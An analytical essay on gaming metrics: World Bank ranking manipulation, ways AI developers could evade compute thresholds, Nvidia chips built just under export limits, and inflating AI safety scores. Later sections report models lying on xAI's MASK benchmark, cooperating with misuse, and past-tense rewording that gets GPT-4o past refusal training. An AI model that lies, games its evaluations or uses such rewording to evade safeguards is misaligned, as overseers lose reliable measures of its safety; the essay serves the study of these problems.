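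Bad statistics can also make a country look poor without anyone intending it. Nigeria's reported GDP rose by 89 percent when its statisticians updated the base year. A government that slightly understated its income to fall below a lending threshold would be hard to detect among errors of that size. Judging by this evidence, some aid-dependent governments probably did this for a while, but nobody has shown that the practice is common.

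### How China kept its rank

World Bank staff compiled the Doing Business scores, so governments could not enter their own. In June 2020 the Bank received internal reports of irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions and paused the next one. An internal review confirmed that someone had changed the data, and the Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who and why. The firm's lawyers interviewed more than three dozen current and former Bank employees and reviewed 80,000 documents. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reports their findings.

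In 2017 the World Bank was asking its member governments for more capital, and China was concerned about how the Bank would recalculate ownership shares. Chinese officials had also complained repeatedly that China's rank of 78th in Doing Business did not reflect its reforms. The Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, said he told them, as he told every country, that the method might need updating but that they should concentrate on reforms that would raise their rank under the existing one. Machen and colleagues say they do not mean to imply that government officials acted inappropriately.

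On 11 October the draft ranking put China 85th. Its score had risen, but countries near it in the ranking had improved more. A manager approved the report for printing on 16 October, and the next day Kim's chief of staff and another aide met the people running the index. They discussed adding data from Hong Kong or Taiwan to China's, although Doing Business ranked the two separately, at 5th and 15th. According to one manager, the staff replied that China's figures were accurate and that the Bank should publish them. The aides still told them to run a simulation that included Hong Kong, which put China 70th.

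Kristalina Georgieva, then the World Bank's chief executive, took over on 18 October and ruled out Hong Kong for political reasons. A manager suggested counting only the higher-scoring city, Beijing or Shanghai, instead of averaging the two. This would not have worked, because the same rule would have raised other countries' scores too. The senior director responsible for the index then advised Georgieva to publish the real numbers with an explanation.

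Later that day, 19 October, a manager heard that Georgieva had asked her adviser Simeon Djankov, one of the founders of Doing Business, to see the report through to publication. A small group of managers looked for figures that were open to some "reasonable question" and that they could change with the "least damage" to the rest of the report. They chose three, in the sections on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes.

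Staff had originally withheld some points from China's credit figure for a law on secured transactions, such as loans backed by collateral, but they later awarded more. The managers chose this change because experts disagreed about the law's effect, which made the new figure defensible, and because the law was unique to China, so no other country's score would move.

Together the changes added nearly a point to China's score, more than India gained from faster company registration. China rose from 85th to 78th, the same rank as the year before.

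Kim said his aides might have taken his wish to be informed as an instruction, but also that they were unlikely to have acted on their own. Machen and colleagues found no proof that Kim directly ordered improper changes. Djankov denied any role in revising the report and said he did not remember writing "Excellent work. Please go ahead with report publication" in reply to the list of altered figures. He said he had been in London for most of the period, but the Bank's access records placed him in its Washington offices. The senior director conceded that managers had made "judgment calls" to accommodate geopolitics, and recalled Georgieva thanking him for doing his "bit for multilateralism".

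Georgieva denied bringing in Djankov. She later became head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, by Niepelt, quotes a statement issued by the IMF in which she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her. In October 2021 the IMF's board said the evidence it had reviewed did not conclusively demonstrate that she had played an improper role, and she kept her post.

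### Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan

By 2019 Djankov was a director in the department that produced the index. That August, a draft list of the countries that had improved most put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Machen and colleagues report that Djankov told the team to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. An employee he sent to Jordan to check its reforms reported that the data were correct. The team then looked for ways to raise Saudi Arabia above Jordan.

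On 30 September staff raised Saudi Arabia's legal-rights index from 3 to 4 and lowered the reported time companies needed to comply with a new value-added tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax system, so they adjusted its figure too, but this didn't change its overall rank.

Djankov said that the push came from two senior officials in the Bank's Middle East department, who thought that Jordan's economic troubles would make its first place look absurd. Both denied suggesting that Jordan should lose first place. Machen and colleagues thought Djankov had other motives. Saudi Arabia was paying the World Bank for advice, some of it on subjects that Doing Business measured. Djankov had predicted in a speech there in January that the advice would bring large gains in the index.

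In Azerbaijan's case, the alteration lowered the score instead of raising it. Djankov suspected the country's government of influencing the private-sector experts who answered the World Bank's questions. The team checked and confirmed most of the country's reforms, but on his orders it left out reforms in three areas. Azerbaijan's score fell by nearly two points, and the country lost its place among the top improvers. Djankov also brought forward a change in how the index measured the protection of minority investors, after hearing that it would lower Azerbaijan's score, and the change lowered many other countries' scores too.

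Djankov told the investigators that a manager had decided to leave out the reforms, a claim they did not find credible. He defended the decision as correct and said the new method was more accurate, but accepted that he might have been wrong to introduce it without telling governments first.

His suspicion was plausible, since a government that can coach respondents can game an index without changing anything else. Someone must be able to discard answers that look coached. But if one official can overrule both the data and the people who checked them, a country's score depends on what that official thinks of its government.

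### Why the staff went along

The World Bank was owned by the governments it was ranking. In 2017 it needed capital from them, and it also sold some of them advice on how to improve their rankings. Employees who worked on the index said that colleagues in the advisory business lobbied them on behalf of client countries. Most of the staff the investigators interviewed mentioned this conflict of interest. After the 2018 edition, the Bank's leaders worked with China on new advisory projects to improve the country's results. An AI evaluator that relies on a developer for access or fees has a similar reason to avoid offending that developer.

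Some of the people who entered the data also depended on short-term contracts, and losing one could mean having to leave the United States. Employees said that Djankov had boasted at a team meeting of connections in the ethics office and warned that he would find out who complained. They raised their concerns with management only after he had left the Bank.

Much of the method was unwritten, which left room for discretion and gave staff who wanted to refuse an order no written rule to cite. Djankov justified leaving out Azerbaijan's reforms by citing an "Uzbekistan Protocol" that let staff hold back suspicious reforms, but some of his colleagues had never heard of it as an established rule. Others insisted that nobody could change the method and apply the change in the same edition, but no one could produce that rule in writing.

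Nobody outside the Bank was checking either. Comparing China's figures with firms' experience would not have exposed the changes, because the firm surveys already disagreed with Doing Business for legitimate reasons. The internal reports came nearly three years after the changes. Paul Romer, formerly the Bank's chief economist, was responsible for the 2017 edition. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, he recalls that he had expressed deep concern about how easily someone could manipulate the rankings.

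Machen and colleagues recommended written procedures, routine independent audits and access to the underlying data for outside researchers. They also suggested keeping the rankings within the Doing Business team until the report was final. Without the draft of 11 October, Kim's aides would not have known that China was about to fall to 85th. The World Bank closed the index instead, so these safeguards were never tested there.

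## Staying under compute and chip limits

World Bank managers raised China's score by altering figures that other people had compiled. An AI developer estimates its own training compute, so it could alter the figure without having to pressure anyone else. It can also lower the figure honestly by finding a way to train an equally good model with fewer operations.

### Estimating training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a common approximation for dense language models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text:

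$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

*C* is the training compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10 percent below the EU's threshold. Another 1.7 trillion tokens would put it over. The same formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This matches the Austrian estimate that *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites.

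For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula greatly overstates compute if it counts all of them. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are used for each token. Counting all the parameters gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the threshold, but the correct calculation counts only the active ones and gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under it.

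A developer can instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed it achieved. Suppose 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips run for 26.3 days. If they average 40 percent of peak speed, the total is 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 45 percent it is 1.01 × 10²⁵, and the model carries systemic risk.

The European Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent, so a model reported at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have taken 1.17 × 10²⁵. Developers must document their assumptions, and the margin doesn't entitle them to pick the lowest figure in the range. But an official would struggle to prove that a developer assumed 40 percent hardware utilization because of the threshold.

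### What regulators count

The European Commission generally wants developers to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning, which is further training on selected data. A developer that uses a model to generate 100 training samples and keeps the best 10 has to count the computation used to generate all 100.

When counting the computing behind a model, developers may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and research that leads to better training methods. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, media reports indicate that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went into experiments rather than training runs or serving customers. The exclusion is reasonable, since one experiment may help a dozen later models, but the count for a released model can omit most of the computing its developer used to learn how to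 build it.

Developers may also leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data if the data are public. A 400-billion-parameter model needs roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP to generate a trillion tokens. A developer whose total is otherwise 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cross the threshold by generating those tokens unless it published them. Publishing would also give the data to its competitors, which makes the loophole less attractive.

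A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.9 × 10²⁴. The modified model took 1.19 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, but neither company has exceeded its limit, because the original is below the threshold and the modification used less than a third of the original compute. If the first company had done the extra training itself, or paid someone else to do it, the Commission would have counted all the compute toward one model.

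These tests don't settle a model's classification. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it can't use its safety measures to support that argument.

California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to the statutory text on CounselStack. The law covers developers that intend to use that much compute as well as those that already have. Legislators narrowed the bill to satisfy opponents. They excluded models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according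 to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

New York's threshold has matched California's since legislators removed its cost test and its clause on distilled models. A small model trained on a frontier model's output therefore appears to fall outside both laws unless its own training uses more than 10²⁶ operations.

### More capability without more counted compute

Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a range of roughly five to 14 months. At that rate, a model that took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train could be matched two years later with 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, trained with a third of the compute set by the EU threshold, performed comparably to leading closed models of its time in DeepSeek's own tests.

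A fixed threshold can also become outdated because spending on training grows, which pushes more models above it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the European Commission's priorities for the year, but by April the Commission had not committed to an update. Raising the threshold would exempt unremarkable models, but also dangerous ones trained more efficiently.

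Distillation is the most obvious way a developer could stay under a threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that a small "student" model trained on the output of a large "teacher" can reach similar capability with up to ten times less compute. The typical reduction is probably smaller. Some of the paper's examples show only that the student is much smaller than the teacher, and in one plotted comparison, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute.

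They describe a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold but releases only the student. Five months later, the Commission decided that developers need not count the teacher's training. The Act might still apply to the teacher, because the Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes essential to a product or service. Whether training a student is such a process is debatable.

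Pistillo and Villalobos suggest regulating the student model whenever its teacher exceeds the threshold, or using a threshold ten times lower for distilled models. Either rule would close the gap in principle, but a regulator would have to know that the developer had used distillation, and couldn't learn this from the student's own FLOP count.

Developers can also enlarge an existing model and continue training it, which saved between 20 and 76 percent of the compute in the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos collected. The EU rules mostly deal with this, because a developer that starts from existing weights has to count the compute used to train them. Any remaining saving over training from scratch is an ordinary efficiency gain.

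The last route is to use more computation after training. A model can write many answers to a question and pick the best, or reason at length before it replies. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation than usual on each request can replace a roughly hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁶. Neither the EU nor the US thresholds they examined include this extra computation. Avoiding a law this way is expensive if millions of people use the model, because the developer pays for the extra computation on every request. It could suit someone with one valuable task, such as finding a way into a bank's network.

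### Ordinary engineering or gaming

OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how these methods can lower a compute figure even when nobody is trying to avoid a threshold. Each earlier GPT release was roughly 100 times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and continuing that trend would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP for the initial training alone. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, while outperforming it on many useful tasks.

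The saving came from new methods in the later stages of training that taught models to reason. In Epoch AI's round-number example, a developer that had spent $200 million on initial training and $2 million on later training could get the same overall performance with $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI needed more time and experiments to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, and Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding. Epoch AI doesn't mention regulation among the reasons for the smaller training run, and it expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6.

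In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models were trained with less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so most of those models would have been above the EU's threshold but below California's threshold of 10²⁶. California's threshold would have missed much of the frontier even if no developer had tried to avoid it.

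A regulator could separate ordinary engineering from deliberate gaming by asking whether the developer would have made the same choice without the threshold. Distillation usually passes this test because small models cost less to run. It is harder to explain a training run that stops at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP while the model is still improving, or a series of unrelated companies that each add slightly less than a third of the original model's training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos describe ways developers could avoid the rules, but they don't identify any developer that designed its training to do so. A leading company has little reason to, because meeting the duties that apply above 10²⁵ FLOP costs far less than releasing a second-rate model.

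A model kept under a compute threshold is equally dangerous whatever the developer's motive. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but defend it as an initial filter because developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it, and a high threshold exempts small companies and universities. They think regulators should use compute to decide which models to examine more closely, and then base safety requirements on the examination.

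If a compute threshold is only a first filter, a closer review will clear the harmless models that exceed it. This does less about loopholes, because nobody reviews a model that stays below the threshold. Adjusting the compute count for better algorithms, known as "effective compute", would help in principle, but the size of the adjustment differs between tasks, and developers keep many of their improvements secret. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold is more practical, provided that the Commission finds out about them.

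### Nvidia's chips for China

Chip designers have gamed thresholds far more openly than model developers, and their published specifications show how. A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992. The H100 performs 989 trillion, for a TPP of about 15,800.

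In October 2022 BIS, the US export-control agency, began requiring a licence to sell China chips with both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the connection slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a similarly slowed version of the H100, followed in 2023.

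| Date | US rule for sales to China | Nvidia chip | Relevant figures | What the US government did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence at a TPP of 4,800 and a connection of 600 GB/s | A800, H800 | TPP 4,992 and about 15,800; connection 400 GB/s | Dropped the connection test in October 2023 |
| October 2023 | Licence at a TPP of 4,800, or less for dense chips | H20 | TPP 2,368; density 2.9; memory speed 4,000 GB/s; connection 900 GB/s | Required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 |
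| April 2025 | Licence for the H20 and chips with similar memory or connection speeds | RTX 6000D | Memory speed 1,398 GB/s | Agreed in the summer of 2025 to license the H20 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review below a TPP of 21,000 and a memory speed of 6,500 GB/s | H200 (an existing chip) | TPP about 15,800; memory speed 4,800 GB/s | Restricted rented computing in November 2026 |

The H800 could keep the H100's TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold, because BIS required a licence only for chips that reached both the performance and connection-speed thresholds. The slower connection made large training runs harder, since thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that hid much of the delay, and they trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s.

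The 2023 rules were harder to get around. BIS dropped the connection test and added limits on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 to 2,400 could go to China freely if its density was below 3.2. From 2,400 upwards, the density had to be below 1.6. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. If it had been 2 percent faster, it would have been subject to the 1.6 limit and exceeded it.

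Nvidia's other products for China followed the same pattern. The L20 had a density of about 3.14, just under the 3.2 threshold, and the smaller L2 had a TPP of about 1,540, just under 1,600. The RTX 4090 D, a slower version of a gaming card, had a TPP of about 4,700 when the limit was 4,800. Chip designers can stop within a percent or two of a threshold because they know exactly what a chip will score. A government can't choose its corruption score this precisely, because outside assessors estimate it with plenty of error.

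The H20 had about 15 percent of the H100's processing performance, so it was much weaker for training large models, but it was very good for running them. How fast a chip generates text often depends on how fast it can read its memory, and the H20's memory was faster than the original H100's. As developers moved towards models that reason at length before answering, a system's capability came to depend more on running the model, and the 2023 rule did not measure how well a chip did this. BIS restricted high-speed memory in December 2024, but only when companies sold it separately from a processor.

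Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a redesigned chip let China do AI, she would control it the very next day. The next administration imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20 about 16 months later. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in its last quarter before the requirement took full effect, and took a $4.5 billion charge for the stock and orders it was left with. By August 2025, Reuters was reporting that Nvidia had a chip for China, the RTX 6000D, with a memory speed of 1,398 gigabytes per second, just under the new limit of 1,400.

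That summer the administration reversed course and agreed to license the H20, with 15 percent of the revenue going to the government. In January 2026 it opened case-by-case review to the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance. Nvidia didn't have to design a new chip this time, because the H200 was well below the TPP threshold of 21,000. AMD's existing MI325X also fits, with a TPP of about 20,900. The small gap suggests that officials set the threshold to include chips already on sale, though they may have had other reasons.

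The November 2026 rule on rented chips limits total performance, so dividing the same computing power among weaker chips doesn't get around it. But the limit of 12 million TPP still allows a model developer to rent about 760 H100s. Running for a year at 40 percent of peak speed, these would perform roughly 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, almost the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in a little over four months. A Chinese company might also rent from several unconnected data centres, each below the limit, although splitting one training run between them would be slow and awkward.

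### Access by country

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion rule, which divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most countries were in the middle group, where each country's ordinary imports were capped at 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A country could double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington.

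A company in the middle group could also import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without using any of the national cap. Thirty companies at that limit could import 51,000 a year, more than their country's three-year allowance. Anyone willing to set up enough companies could therefore have got around the cap, unless officials noticed who owned them. The rule was never tested, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of it was due to apply.

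No published score determined which group a country was in. A government in the middle group therefore couldn't reach the top group by gaming a score, but it also had no list of reforms that would get it there. Poland and Switzerland were in the middle group, and their governments naturally responded by complaining to Washington.

Other proposals would give countries a standard to meet. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies, for enforcing agreed safety standards. Members would refuse to export specialised chips to uncertified countries or to import goods from them that were made using AI. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that a group of states regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with other countries and use their control of chips to stop outsiders from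 undercutting them.

Both schemes would resemble the Millennium Challenge Corporation's scorecard, with access to chips as the reward instead of grants, and the evidence from aid suggests some problems. A government can pass an AI safety law in a few months without assigning anyone to enforce it. The Financial Action Task Force, which Trager and colleagues use as a model, found this kind of gap between laws and results. Certifiers would have to examine inspections, prosecutions and what happened to the chips, which takes longer than checking laws and gives governments more to dispute.

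AI certifiers would also need protection from their own member governments. World Bank managers changed China's figures while the Bank was asking its members for capital. An AI certifier would have to judge the United States and China while relying heavily on their money and cooperation, so refusing either a certificate would be much harder than refusing Honduras a grant.

The aid evidence is less useful for predicting how many countries would respond. The statistical studies couldn't reliably detect an MCC effect on policy, but even a government that passed MCC's scorecard couldn't count on a grant, whereas a threshold for chip access could admit every country that met it. Some governments want chips badly enough to make real changes to get them, though they would have less reason to do so if they could buy good chips from China instead.

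Chips are easier to count than vaccinated children because they have serial numbers and sit in large buildings that use a lot of electricity and that inspectors can visit. Even so, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in the previous year. A donor that discovers false reports can stop the next payment, as Gavi did, whereas an exporter that discovers fraud can refuse new chips but can't easily get back the ones already running.

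## Raising a safety score without making the model safer

When deployment depends on a safety benchmark, developers benefit from a good score rather than from a low number, as they do under compute and chip limits. In August 2025, xAI, the company behind the Grok models, made deployment conditional on "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a public honesty benchmark (*Risk Management Framework*, 2025).

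MASK tests whether a model lies, rather than whether it makes mistakes. A tester first gives the model a reason to lie, for example by making it the spokesman for a company with a faulty product, and asks whether the product is safe. In a separate conversation, the tester asks the same question neutrally. If the model calls the product safe as spokesman but unsafe in the neutral conversation, it lied. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) defines the dishonesty rate as the share of the 1,000 questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

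A limit of one half is lenient, since a model could lie on 499 of the 1,000 questions and pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. xAI used MASK because it reasoned that a tendency to deceive could make a model harder to control.

### What happened at xAI's limit

Grok 4's rate was 43 percent, under the limit, when xAI published the rule. Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported 71.9 percent for a programming model that xAI released anyway. xAI did not mention the limit. It said the result raised no serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, though it acknowledged that they could.

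Gallagher objects in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that losing control is arguably a bigger danger with models that act on their own than with chatbots. The framework made an exception for releases whose benefits outweighed the risks a benchmark had identified, but xAI did not invoke it for Grok Code Fast 1.

The next model could answer with or without reasoning first. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives a rate of 47 percent with reasoning and 63 percent without, so the mode without reasoning was over the limit. In November, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported 49 percent with reasoning and 46 percent without. xAI wrote that honesty training had reduced lying in Grok 4.1. Both rates were higher than Grok 4's, but the statement could still be true if Grok 4.1 lied more before the training.

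xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), written to comply with California's SB 53, kept the limit. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) then reported 27 percent, comfortably under it. By the end of June 2026 the numerical limit had disappeared from xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes the MASK result as a release indicator, not a pass/fail test.

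| Date of model card | Model | Dishonesty rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Grok 4 | 43% | MASK |
| 26 August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | MASK |
| 19 September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | MASK |
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | MASK |
| 7 April 2026 | Grok 4.20, single-agent mode | 27% | Modified MASK |
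| Mid-2026 | Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | MASK with new grading rules |

A single result close to the threshold is weak evidence of gaming, even if the 49 percent looks suspicious. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of situations where a model might lie, the margin of error is about 3 points either way, so the true rate could easily have been 47 or 51 percent.

xAI also passed up an easy way to lower a score. When it added a short instruction to answer truthfully to Grok 4 Fast's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, dishonesty fell from 47 to 21 percent with reasoning and from 63 to 54 percent without. xAI published those figures but left the instruction out of the prompt it deployed, although its framework listed such instructions among its safeguards. A company determined to get good MASK results would probably have included it.

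An instruction to be honest would be gaming if a developer used it only during the test. If the developer includes it in every user's conversation, users get more truthful answers, although the improvement may vanish when a business customer writes conflicting instructions. *The MASK Benchmark*, a post introducing the test, reports that such instructions improved honesty by about 12 percent, but that models still lied in many cases.

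Under the scoring formula, a model's dishonesty rate can also fall because it has fewer consistent beliefs, even if it is no more honest about them. Suppose a model has consistent beliefs on 900 of the 1,000 questions and lies on 60 percent of those. Its dishonesty rate across all 1,000 questions is 54 percent, so it fails. If a new version has consistent beliefs on only 800 questions and still lies on 60 percent of those, its rate is 48 percent and it passes.

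Grok 4.20 improved greatly on MASK, a test of whether models lie, but became more vulnerable to system prompts that encourage misuse. xAI suggests that the model lies less because it follows instructions better, and attributes the added vulnerability to the same trait. In xAI's automated audit, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 32 percent of scenarios with such prompts, compared with 16 percent for Grok 4. MASK does not measure this weakness. Other results improved, including how often the model worked against its own user, which fell from 23 to 14 percent.

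The MASK figure also covers only one of the two modes in which xAI released Grok 4.20. xAI did not report a rate for the other mode, in which several agents work together, because the test's instructions interfere with the agents' own. A deployment gate that depends on one benchmark needs a rule for products that the benchmark can't test.

### Scores that rise with general ability

A developer can get a better safety score just by building a more capable model. Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues measured this effect in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected many models' results on capability benchmarks, such as exam questions, arithmetic and common-sense reasoning, and combined each model's results into one capability score. To do this they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the results that varies most across the models. The score accounted for about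 three-quarters of the variation in the capability results.

Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the models are in the same order in both rankings, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. Some safety benchmarks had weak correlations, and tests of hazardous knowledge had strongly negative correlations, because more capable models also answer more questions about dangerous subjects correctly, which lowers their safety scores.

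The scoring formula can matter as much as the questions. Ren and colleagues compared two ways of scoring calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score had a correlation of about 0.95 with capability, while calibration error had a correlation of only about 0.2. A model that is 60 percent confident in every answer and right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time. Both have a calibration error of zero, but their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.24 and 0.09. A gate based on the Brier score would therefore favour the more capable model, even though neither is overconfident.

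The gains can be real despite these correlations, since a model that knows more may repeat fewer myths, which benefits its users. But it would be wrong to credit the gain to safety work or to assume that other kinds of safety improved with it. A fixed pass mark on such a benchmark would also become easier to meet every year, as developers built more capable models for commercial reasons.

Ren and some of the same colleagues later created MASK, which avoids most of this problem by comparing a model's statements with its own beliefs instead of with the truth, since a model that sincerely gets a fact wrong isn't lying. *The MASK Benchmark* reports that larger models tended to be less honest. It presents that trend cautiously, because the trend is weaker under other versions of the metric, but states with confidence that honesty does not improve with scale. So xAI's limit was lenient, but at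 least it used a benchmark that a developer couldn't expect to pass just by making its model bigger.

### Training on the test

Public benchmarks spread across the internet, where developers get training text, so a model can learn test answers without anyone intending it. Esposito and Zhang assume that a question loses its power to distinguish between models in proportion to its exposure, so a question with an exposure of 0.4 keeps 60 percent of that power. They also expect easy questions to leak more than hard ones, because specialists write the hard ones in more controlled settings.

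In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Shuo Yang and colleagues tested how much deliberate cheating could raise a benchmark score. They trained Llama 2 13B, a fairly small model, on reworded versions of questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. The model's score rose from about 55 percent to about 86, close to GPT-4's. The usual check for leaked questions, which looks for matching strings of words, missed the reworded copies.

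Ordinary contamination has a smaller effect. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular public benchmark, in style and difficulty. They reported in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) that some models did up to 8 percent worse on the new problems, while the leading models showed little or no drop. Models that could more easily reproduce GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorisation is part of the cause.

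Both experiments used capability tests, but a safety benchmark could be easier to train for. A model has to solve an arithmetic problem, whereas it can pass a refusal test by learning which requests to turn down. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion tested how well this learning carries over by rewording harmful requests from a public benchmark as questions about how people used to do the same things. GPT-4o complied with 1 percent of the direct requests, but with 20 past-tense attempts per request, it complied at least once for 88 percent of the requests.

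Some of that jump comes from having 20 attempts, and a historical question can get a less useful answer. Still, a benchmark with only direct requests would have made GPT-4o look almost perfectly safe. Similar wording in the training examples and test questions is enough to cause this, even if nobody trains on the benchmark.

The same problem affects xAI's other numerical limit, which required models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The framework did not specify whether this meant questions asked plainly or questions with added text designed to trick the filter that screens them. In xAI's tests, the filter for Grok 4.1 missed 3 percent of the restricted biology questions when they were asked plainly and 20 percent when the text was added. The answer rates could be lower, because the model may refuse a question that gets past the filter. But if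 it had answered every question that got through, it would have passed with the plain questions and failed with the disguised ones.

xAI trains against dishonesty too. For Grok 4.20, xAI penalised deceptive and other harmful behaviour during training, sometimes in environments built to provoke it. This is sensible if the honesty carries over to other situations. If the environments closely resemble MASK, the score will overstate the improvement, and the score alone can't show which of these happened. xAI has not reported training on MASK questions.

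### Picking the best of many versions

Measured scores contain some luck, and a developer that tests often enough can benefit from it. If a model has a probability *p* of passing one test, its probability of passing at least once in *n* independent tries is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A model with a true dishonesty rate of 52 percent should fail xAI's old limit of 50 percent. But on a fresh random set of 1,000 questions, it has about a 10 percent chance of scoring below the limit. With independent tries, the chance of at least one pass exceeds one half after seven tries and reaches 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰) after 20.

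Real attempts are rarely independent. Rerunning a model on the same 1,000 questions repeats most of the chance error from the first run, and versions from one training run resemble each other. If every attempt gave the same result, 20 tries would be no better than one. The 88 percent is therefore near the worst case, but a developer that reports only its best result still has an advantage over one that tests once.

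In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a major leaderboard that rates models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta tested 27 private versions there before it released Llama 4. Developers with this access could publish their best results and keep poor ones private. To see how much luck was involved, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings 17 points apart.

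The operators, LMArena, replied that private testing was open to all developers and that they had published their policy. They also objected to treating the winning version as merely lucky, because a developer that picks its highest-rated version has probably found one that people prefer.

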